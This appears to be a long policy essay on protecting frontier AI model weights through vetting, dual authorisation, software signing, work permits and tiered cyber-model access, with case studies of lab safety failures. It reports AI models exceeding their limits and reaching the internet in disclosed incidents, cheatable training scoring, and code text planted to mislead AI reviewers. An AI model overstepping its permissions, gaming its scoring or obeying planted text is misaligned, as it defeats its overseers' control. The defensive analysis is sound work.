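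Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action, such as decrypting the weights. If the action involves weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce dual authorisation by splitting the decryption key. One custodian holds a string of random digits and the other holds the result of combining the key with that string, so neither string alone reveals anything about the key.

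Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak. A company that cannot be sure of any one employee can at least set up its controls so that a thief would have to recruit two. The NIST guidance they build on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and warns that waiting for a second approval can cause delays in an emergency. The operator can avoid most of that delay by requiring two people to start a job and allowing either of them to stop it alone.

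### What only a government can check

A private employer can pay for a criminal-record check and call a former manager, but it cannot ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant's name appeared in an intercepted message, or ask an allied government about the applicant's years abroad. US law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a crime, but the worst consequence of lying on a company's version is usually dismissal.

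According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, US federal vetting involves several separate decisions, including whether to trust a person with access to buildings and computer systems and whether to trust that person in a job that could materially affect national security. A careful company can probably decide on access almost as well as an agency can, but it lacks the intelligence files for the national security decision.

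The SL5 Task Force is therefore developing two routes. A company could formally partner with the government and have its investigators do the vetting, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. Or the company could apply the five levels on its own, ideally with some government information. Nevo includes personnel security in his proposed national programme, and ClearanceJobs reports that a provision in the US Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an AI security playbook covering insider threats and clearances. Under either route, it is still unclear how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to the same standard, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question.

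Government clearance has also failed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Better vetting reduces the need for escorts and second approvals but doesn't eliminate it.

### Software and outside data

Only software on a list of authorised programs may run inside an enclave, a rule Thiergart and colleagues call deny-all, permit-by-exception. A developer submits a particular version of a program, other staff test it, and an authorised person adds a digital signature. The accelerators check the signature before they run anything, including the small routines that do the arithmetic. The company also has to review the list periodically, because flaws may be discovered in versions it has already approved.

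A valid signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. Evidence of safety has to come from testing, which can fall behind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks a model learns from by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could return to training.

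Outside data needs similar treatment. Thiergart and colleagues want the staging area to screen prompts, code, configuration files, pictures and sound as well as training data. Staff need to review only a sample of the quarantined data, provided the sample is large enough to show whether the detector works. The company also records which version of the detector screened which data, so that it can rescan old data when the detector improves.

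Some malicious code contains text meant to mislead AI systems that review code. If an AI reviewer can approve software by itself, that text could lead it to approve the code it is supposed to catch. A person should therefore make the final decision on anything that enters an enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues relax the rules elsewhere on the private network, where code can run in confined environments before passing full human review. A researcher can try an idea there without waiting for a signature, then submit for review only the version that needs the weights.

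### AI agents

An insider is someone who can do harm through access that an organisation has granted. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that AI models increasingly have authorised access to sensitive information and networks. The paper adopts the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that an insider causes "wittingly or unwittingly". An agent that deletes a safety log by mistake therefore counts, and nobody has to settle whether a model can have bad intentions. Thiergart and colleagues also treat misaligned models as insiders, but their first version contains no measures specific to such models, so an operator has to assemble the rules from other sources.

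Each agent needs its own identity, separate from that of the employee who started it. If it works under the employee's account, no one can tell from the log whether the agent or the employee opened a file. A company may run a thousand copies of one model at once, so the identity should also distinguish one run from another. Anthropic asks external testers to keep API keys, the credentials a program uses to call a model, outside the environment where the agent works.

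An agent's permissions should cover only the files and commands that the task needs, and should end with the task. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reconstructs a typical arrangement from AI developers' public documents. Agents may run commands on an approved list, a person usually has to approve anything else, and staff normally review the agents' code before it is merged into the company's codebase. The reconstruction describes a generic company, so any one developer's practice may differ.

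Written instructions should match the technical limits. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, testers told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic suspects that the false statement may have led the models to doubt whether the systems they reached were real. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet", which remains true whether or not the connection is open.

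Agents also act faster than people can supervise them. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough. An agent that took one action every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time. If Anthropic's newer classifier for test environments detects an attempt to break out, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

The experiments that agents design run outside the weight enclave, so an agent can propose one and read the results without access to the weight file. If an experiment needs the weights, the agent may write the code, but people should test and sign it like any other program.

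An operator shouldn't yet relax these limits for an agent because it has a good test record. In its later assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic concedes that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests such as a faulty exercise with no permitted solution. Until such tests have a better record, an operator should treat every agent like an escorted visitor. The operator also shouldn't accept approvals from two copies of the same model as dual authorisation, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

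### A permit for one job

A clearance lets a person do a certain kind of work for a year or more. Refineries, mines and shipyards also require a permit to work for each dangerous job. The permit lists the task, place, people, hazards and precautions, and expires at a set time, often the end of the shift. The person in charge of the plant signs to release the equipment, and the leader of the crew signs to accept it. Both sign again when the work is over, so that nobody restarts a machine with someone still inside.

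The system works only if staff can see every permit that affects the same equipment. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve connected to a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump failed. The night shift knew about a permit for maintenance that had not yet begun on the first pump, but they did not know about the separate permit for the valve. They started the pump, gas condensate leaked out past the plate, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people.

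The same kind of permit would suit interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model and sometimes needs direct access to its weights. In this invented example, the researcher wants to work on the frontier checkpoint that is rated Critical as a precaution.

| Entry | Sample permit |
|---|---|
| Task | Record which internal features are active while the model answers 5,000 stored prompts. No training and no changes to the weights. |
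| Place | Weight enclave, rack 7, with no other jobs on the rack |
| People | Helen Marsh, researcher (SenL-4); Viktor Toth and Joan Pereira, weight custodians (SenL-5) |
| Software | Recording program, version 3.2, tested and signed on Monday |
| Account | New account that can read one checkpoint and write to one folder |
| AI agents | None in the enclave. One agent outside may analyse the released results. |
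| Hazards | Results could carry parts of the weights out. Answers could contain working exploits. Copies could remain in memory. |
| Precautions | No more than 200 MB of summary figures leaves the enclave. The answers stay inside. Toth clears the memory. |
| Stop if | The program opens a network connection, reaches the output limit or fails its signature check |
| Valid | Tuesday, 09:00 to 17:00. The account closes at 17:00. |
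| Approval | Dana Fitch, who is responsible for the checkpoint, and Pereira, after both have read the test report |
| Hand-back | Marsh confirms that the work is over. Toth confirms that the memory is clear and the account closed, and records how much data left. Both sign, with the time. |

If Marsh hasn't finished by 17:00, she needs a new permit. The 200 MB would take about 27 minutes to leave through a 1-megabit-per-second exit and is a ten-thousandth of a 2-terabyte weight file. Ten thousand such permits would add up to the whole file, so whoever issues them should keep a running total.

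The issuer should also check for other permits on the same rack. If an engineer had permission to switch off the exit log for maintenance on Tuesday afternoon, there would be no independent record of what Marsh's program sent out. Each permit would be reasonable on its own, as the two on Piper Alpha were.

### What Anthropic reports, and which insiders it excludes

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Its most autonomous internal agents run in sandboxes or under classifiers that check their actions,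 and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

These are the right measures, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts before or after the reduction, so outsiders cannot judge its size. The company also admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that other organisations ran on its models.

Anthropic's formal security commitments cover only some insiders. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied its ASL-3 standards, a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The security standard covers threats from criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. Earlier that month, Anthropic had changed a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The text had previously excluded only insiders who were both, described as "highly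 sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the change widened the exclusion considerably.

ASL-3's explicit exclusion of some insiders is more useful than a claim to stop everyone, since few companies could stop an engineer trained by an intelligence agency. But an agency that wanted a frontier checkpoint would look for such a person. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the shared number doesn't mean that ASL-3 and SL3 offer the same protection.

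In version 3.4 of its policy, the current one, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry once models can automate AI research. Developers should then be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest access could not do much more harm, which would probably mean restricting everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone. It does plan to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Such logs may reveal a theft, but often only after the weights have been taken.

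### How admission decays

An access system that is strict when it opens can become lax two years later without anyone deciding to relax it. Comparing two records kept by different staff reveals each kind of loosening.

| What goes wrong | Records to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody withdraws old permissions | Access list and personnel list | A former team member can still read the weights |
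| Staff share credentials | Door log and login log | Someone is logged in at a console but never entered the room |
| Exceptions become routine | Exception register and calendar | The same one-week exception appears for the tenth time |
| Approvers stop reading | Approval times and length of each request | Approval of a 400-line change after 20 seconds |

The NIST control that Open Security Architecture reproduces requires an organisation to change physical keys and lock combinations when someone who holds them transfers or leaves. The organisation needs to change any passwords that person holds too. An AI agent does not resign or change jobs as an employee does, so the organisation has to change the agent's credentials when its task ends.

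Exceptions are harder to notice because each one may be sensible. Reviewers check one change at a time, so nobody may notice the combined effect of forty small changes. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents describe the tools that enforce access rules quite fully but do not name anyone who writes and maintains the rules. The documents also identify someone who can temporarily extend a model's use before an audit, but no one with the matching power to reduce it. Companies may well have such people and not publish their names. An operator should still make one named person responsible for each access policy and give that person the authority to tighten it.

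The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic would have found it within a day if it had counted the conversations that skipped the filter, by type of user.

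Reviewers approve requests carelessly partly because they have too many to read. A reviewer who receives 120 requests a day and needs ten minutes for each would have to work 20 hours, so they will only glance at most of them. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. Managers can look for careless approval in the approval record. If one request in 50 has a serious fault, a reviewer who catches every fault has less than a 2% chance of approving 200 in a row. A run that long suggests that the reviewer has stopped reading the requests, although it could also happen if the team submitting them is unusually careful.

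Records are useful only if someone reads them in time. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July took place in April and went undetected for about three months. The evidence was in Anthropic's evaluation transcripts, but the company began reviewing them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

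### Costs to researchers and to privacy

Nobody has measured how many thefts staff vetting prevents, but a simple calculation can compare it with a shorter access list. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights. If 500 people have access, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 39%. Vetting that halves the number of potential thieves reduces it to 22%. Cutting the list to 20 people reduces it to 2% without vetting, so nobody has to disclose their debts. The real rate is unknown, and a spy agency would concentrate on the 20, so the shorter list's actual benefit would be smaller. It would still reduce the risk more than vetting.

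The 480 people who lose access have to wait for permits, signatures and escorts. If two custodians must be present, a four-hour repair by an outside technician takes eight hours of custodian time, and ten such repairs a week would occupy two custodians full time. An operator that employs fewer custodians to save money will get longer queues, and people who are waiting ask for standing exceptions.

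Employees lose privacy, and so to some extent do their families, because a form modelled on the SF-86 asks about relatives, money and foreign contacts. Personnel files can help reveal a risk, because conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, but NIST warns that using these files raises serious privacy concerns. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy laws or the Illinois law on biometric data. Vetting can also turn into discrimination against people with family abroad. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), which bind US agencies, prohibit unlawful discrimination and require fairness and respect for everyone under investigation. A private company should promise at least these protections, along with a way to appeal.

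The completed forms are also a hazard. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A spy agency that stole a company's file on the debts and foreign relatives of its weight custodians would know whom to approach and how. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless require the form at every level, including SenL-1, whose holders have only basic company access, which is hard to reconcile with a graded approach. An operator could reasonably limit the full form to SenL-4 and SenL-5, use ordinary employment checks for everyone else, and store the completed forms as securely as the weights.

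## Granting outside users graded access

Most people who use a restricted model do so over the internet, and the provider decides how much of the model each of them can access. The provider knows far less about these users than about its own staff, so being able to revoke their access matters a great deal.

### Five degrees of access to a model

| Degree of access | What the user gains | What the provider can still withdraw |
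|---|---|---|
| Filtered queries | Answers to ordinary questions | The account and all future answers |
| Queries with fewer safeguards | Answers on sensitive work, such as a working exploit | Future answers, but not an exploit the model has already written |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | A version trained on the user's own data, possibly without refusals | The new version, as long as the provider holds it |
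| Internal inspection | Measurements of what happens inside the model as it answers | Future measurements, but not data the user has taken away |
| A copy of the weights | Full use of the model, with the power to alter and copy it | Updates, support and legal permission |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three broader groups. It defines black-box access as asking questions and reading the answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) considers typical of most outside evaluations. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, so their results depend heavily on technique. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning or a limited view of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. White-box access opens the internals fully. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that questions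 miss, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do, so a safety tester may need more access than the provider's biggest customer.

Even filtered queries can give away part of a model's value through distillation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts. Distillers had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning, so Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from doing this. Outside users can learn more if they also see numbers from inside the model. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer of the weights of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using probabilities that the public interface returned with its answers.

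A provider can keep more of its ability to withdraw access by letting testers inspect a model only in a clean room, an isolated environment for handling sensitive information. If the data stays there, the provider can withdraw a tester's access almost as fully as it can for someone who only queries the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes blocking these dual-use requests for most users but allowing them for authorised ones. The developer then needs a filter that resists manipulation and a way to identify trusted users. It also has to monitor trusted accounts, since one may have been stolen.

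OpenAI's version began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. It has two tiers above ordinary use. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red also covers exploit development and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission.

A user's tier determines which abilities of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, they can access. OpenAI says that by late November, Astra refused fewer requests from Red members but kept its standard safeguards for Blue members and ordinary users. It says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members too. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

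Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. Organisations describe their security work, and those applying for Red face stronger checks. After approval, an administrator has to switch on access for particular people or projects. Members may not resell access or build it into products for customers. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

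OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on advanced security requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier Red model. Blue made little difference because it removes only the separate filters that screen requests, and the model itself still refuses most of this work. The test leaves out the everyday defensive tasks OpenAI designed Blue for, so it provides little evidence about Blue's value to its members.

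Vetting the user doesn't prevent the model from exceeding its instructions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes a test of GPT-6 Cyber without the safety instructions that OpenAI gives it in normal use. The model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of the runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders have verified little about the model so far.

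### Anthropic's one model under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. It is allowed to look for flaws in software, but Anthropic's safeguards send requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to its Opus models, along with research questions in the life sciences. Anthropic estimates that the newer cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session than those on Fable 5 did.

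Vetted users can access Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, which Anthropic developed with the US government. OpenAI is building a similar programme for biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits that programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three cybersecurity tiers on 6 October. The conditions in the table come from Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

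| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

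A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must prove that it runs a serious security programme. It can do this with a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has been paying outsiders for at least a year. The company must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile.

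The guide calls for the organisation to attest that it meets other conditions, including background checks and control of employees' devices. An attestation without a fresh check is only an assumed survey. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules. A workspace stays inactive until its settings comply, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

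Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it normally requires members to let it retain their data. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety alerts, so most Bedrock customers can't join.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of the access tiers in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges simulating multi-stage cyber operations. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and the model completed 34, so the 16 failures were due to the model's limits rather than the safeguards.

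The sample is small. Even if the 50 attempts were independent, seeing no blocks would be consistent with a true block rate of up to about 6%. Still, Defense Access clearly allows very little attack work, much like Daybreak Blue, so someone who lies to get into either company's lower tier gains little help with attacks.

### Customers who rent or buy chips

A cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents its chips, much as a model's provider can close an account, but a manufacturer has little control over chips it has sold and shipped.

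The main proposal for rented chips is to identify customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules against money laundering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers verify who a customer is, record what the customer plans to do and confirm that the project complies with safety rules. Only approved customers could then use enough compute to train a frontier model. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists inconsistent customer verification among the current gaps at cloud providers.

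A customer can also divide work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. This is awkward for training, because the machines must keep exchanging gradients, but easy for running many separate copies of a finished model. Customer identification is therefore likely to be more useful for detecting a large training run than for detecting the use of stolen weights.

Governments use export licences to control chips that leave the country. The exporter tells officials what it is shipping, who will receive it and for what purpose. Officials can then refuse the licence, approve it or attach conditions. After delivery, they can prosecute a violation or refuse the next licence. Chips that report their location would help officials notice if a buyer moved them.

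In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 of the then-leading chips through 2027, though approved companies could obtain more. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

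Country tiers are easy to apply, but they are a crude way to assess buyers. Switzerland was in the middle tier, so a large data centre there could count towards a cap regardless of its owner's plans. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It argued that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with middle-tier countries.

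The administration didn't introduce new tiers at that point. It kept the older licence requirements for China and several dozen other countries, and negotiated large sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates individually. In January 2026 the Department of Commerce began reviewing licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Its conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and adequate security at the buyer.

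### Screening 1,000 applicants

Every check on applicants admits some harmful people and refuses some honest ones. *BioTIER* (2026), which concerns the biological requests that models should refuse, gives several reasons why checks fail: researchers may share their logins, impostors can fake an identity, and proof of identity doesn't reveal intent. The paper proposes keeping material on the most dangerous pathogens restricted even for verified researchers.

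Suppose 1,000 people apply for access to a cyber model, and 20 of them intend harm. The provider can run a basic check of identity and employment, or a stricter one that also requires certificates, references and samples of past work. All the rates here are assumptions, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such figures on its programme pages.

| | Basic check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
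| Chance of refusing a harmful applicant | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of refusing a legitimate applicant | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful users admitted | 4 | 1 |
| Legitimate users refused | 49 | 196 |
| Legitimate users as a share of all refusals | 75% | 91% |

The stricter check keeps out three more harmful users and refuses 147 more legitimate ones, or 49 for each additional harmful user. It is worth using if admitting one harmful user would do more than 49 times as much damage as refusing one legitimate user. That seems likely for a model that can break into hardened systems and unlikely for one that explains malware reports.

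The result depends heavily on how many applicants intend harm, which the provider doesn't know. If only 2 in 1,000 do, the stricter check refuses about 500 legitimate users for each additional harmful one it keeps out.

Using both checks reduces the number of legitimate users who are refused or limited. Suppose everyone takes the basic check, and only people who want to develop exploits take the stricter one. This group includes all 20 harmful applicants and 100 legitimate ones. The basic check refuses 49 legitimate applicants overall. Within the exploit group, it passes 4 harmful applicants and 95 legitimate ones. The stricter check then turns away 19 of those 95, who keep the lower tier. The expected number of harmful users in the upper tier falls to 0.2, and the checks refuse or limit 68 legitimate users instead of 196. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If a forged company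 registration gets past both, all four harmful users could still reach the upper tier.

The provider also has to decide how often people may apply. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. If the outcome of each application is independent, allowing one retry under the stricter check cuts the number of legitimate users refused from 196 to 39 and raises the number of harmful users admitted from 1 to 2. Both figures are better than those for the basic check. After ten attempts each, however, about 8 of the 20 harmful applicants would get in. A provider should therefore allow one retry but require new evidence for any more, especially since an honest applicant who lacks a certificate will fail for the same reason every time.

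### Who is left out, and for how long

Large companies have had an advantage in these programmes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos in April, began with about 50 partners. Most were American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic merged Glasswing into its verification programme in October, existing members moved to Specialized Access without needing new approval for the models they already used.

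Anthropic has a separate route for small testing firms that lack the usual accreditation. They can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also invites applications from nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. These subsidies don't help independent researchers, who can't apply for either company's red-team tier however good their record is.

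Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI argued against restricting powerful cyber models to a small group of approved partners. In November the company nevertheless released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers first, with the remaining Red customers due to get access within weeks. The two companies now disagree more about how quickly to admit more people than about whether to restrict such models.

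Foreign organisations have had to wait longer. VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that banks, regulators and governments outside the United States lobbied for access to Mythos or for reports of what it had found. Until shortly before June, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only foreign organisation known to have access. Anthropic then admitted about 150 organisations across more than 15 countries, but when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited access to a set of US organisations. Anthropic promises further expansion overseas in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, and says it is working with the US government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible.

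Some caution about foreign applicants is reasonable, because a reviewer in California can check an American company more easily than one whose records are in an unfamiliar registry. But that difficulty comes from the limits of the check and is not evidence about the applicant. It also means that a foreign power company seeking Specialized Access depends on a review that involves another country's government.

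The most serious objection is that the restrictions may stop defenders but not attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers said Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If such a model is as capable as a restricted one, vetting mainly delays people who obey the rules. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

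OpenAI replies that trusted defenders need good tools before attackers adapt, and Anthropic likewise gave Mythos to defenders first so that they could find flaws early. This is a sound argument for a temporary restriction. According to Help Net Security, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of them were critical or high in severity. However, these are counts of flaws found, and an attacker with an open-weight model can still exploit any that remain unrepaired.

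## Verifying what a zone contains and whether its barriers work

Vetting, permits and access tiers protect only the copies of a model that the operator knows about, and only if the barriers around them work. A hazard survey therefore has to check for unknown copies and test the barriers. Official US investigators have examined three failures in which staff relied on records, a weak test or an incomplete list: a burst drum of nuclear waste, live anthrax shipped as dead, and smallpox forgotten in a cold room.

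### A drum described by its paperwork

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico buries plutonium-contaminated waste from nuclear weapons work in a deep salt bed. On 14 February 2014 a drum burst there and released radioactive material into the environment. The Department of Energy (2015) reports that 21 people received low-level contamination. Its independent technical team traced the release to a reaction between chemically incompatible materials in Drum 68660.

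WIPP had accepted the drum based mainly on "acceptable knowledge", the industry's term for a description of waste that staff compile from records and procedures. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which packed the drum, was disposing of nitrate salts. Nitrates supply oxygen to a fire, so specialists had advised mixing them with an inorganic absorbent such as clay. The laboratory's written procedure called for an organic absorbent instead, and workers used a wheat-based cat litter, which can fuel a fire. The paperwork sent to WIPP still described waste that met its rules.

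A chemist who read the label on the litter bag could have caught the mistake. A laboratory test on a few grams of the mixture might have caught it, if the test ran long enough at the right temperature. An X-ray of the closed drum probably would not have caught it, because an X-ray shows shapes and free liquid but can hardly distinguish wheat from clay.

WIPP buried no more waste for nearly three years. In July 2017 the Department of Energy issued criteria for oxidising chemicals and published *Implementation of Chemical Evaluation Requirements for Transuranic Waste Disposal* (Moon, Barkley and Poppiti, 2017), whose procedures include a written evaluation of chemical compatibility. The department later revised the criteria (Department of Energy, 2018), removing the chapter on test methods and exempting some Los Alamos nitrate waste that already had approved treatment plans.

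The system continues to rely on records. Under the New Mexico Environment Department's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Hazardous Waste Facility Permit Attachment C4* (2024), a site may add X-rays or a visual examination, unless the Department of Energy has already accepted the records as sufficient. The New Mexico department's July 2026 permit lists chemical incompatibility among the acceptance criteria and provides for technical reviews at the sites that produce the waste. The reforms therefore mostly improved the records and how they are checked. This is defensible because opening every drum would expose workers to plutonium, but the system still depends on somebody noticing when a record is wrong.

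### Anthrax with a death certificate

Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, treated anthrax spores with gamma rays to kill them, then supplied them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. Dugway tested each lot for live spores and then issued a "death certificate". On 22 May 2015 a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, that it had found live spores in a shipment.

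The Maryland company had tested its spores only because they arrived without a certificate, according to BuzzFeed. The other laboratories had certificates and did not test. A critic quoted in the article called that gross negligence. This seems harsh, because most recipients did not normally handle live anthrax, and a test that encourages spores to grow will produce live anthrax if any have survived.

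According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had certified 86 lots since 2004. When it retested the 33 lots still in stock with a new CDC method, it found live spores in 17. Nobody could retest the 53 lots that were no longer in stock. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported in July 2015 that 86 outside laboratories had received live spores. By December the count had risen to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO, the congressional audit office, counts 575 shipments. The Army found that the low concentrations had posed no risk to public health.

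Dugway's test could easily miss a few survivors. The Washington Times (2015) reports that Dugway cultured only 5% of each sample, the smallest share among the military laboratories. If a lot contains ten live spores spread at random, a 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none. A clean result gives 95% confidence only that the lot contains fewer than 59 live spores, assuming every live spore in the sample grows. Dugway also tested soon after irradiation, when damaged spores may not yet have recovered. The Army could not determine whether the new method would have found the survivors at the time or whether some spores had repaired themselves in storage.

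A larger sample would have helped, but no sample could have supported the claim on the certificate. The Army points out that guaranteeing a lot contains no live spores would require testing all of it, which would use up the lot. The Army recommended that regulators define "non-viable" in a way that a laboratory can demonstrate, and consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone.

The official inquiries differ about the staff. The Defense Department's July review, as summarised by Inside Defense, found that staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, and blamed weaknesses in the protocols for radiation dosing, testing and preventing contamination. The Army's December report found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly completed death certificates. Neither inquiry identified a single cause. Inspectors had visited every two or three years, usually by appointment,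 but they checked written procedures and the cleanliness of the rooms, not how Dugway produced the spores.

The Defense Department stopped shipments in July 2015, and the CDC suspended Dugway's registration to handle dangerous pathogens in August. U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015) describes reforms that include quality assurance, peer review and putting the Army in charge of the military's work in this area. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reported progress on the Army's 35 recommendations but still called for better management.

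### Smallpox in a shared cold room

After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories were supposed to destroy their remaining virus or send it to one of two official repositories, in the United States and Russia. On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland. He opened some cardboard boxes that were not his and found sealed glass vials, one with the typed label "Variola", the name of the smallpox virus.

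According to FDA (2016), the boxes held 327 vials, six of them labeled as smallpox. The dates on the labels ran from 1946 to 1964. The building was constructed in 1968, so someone must have brought the vials in, but no investigation established who. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty when he arrived. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that two of the vials contained live virus.

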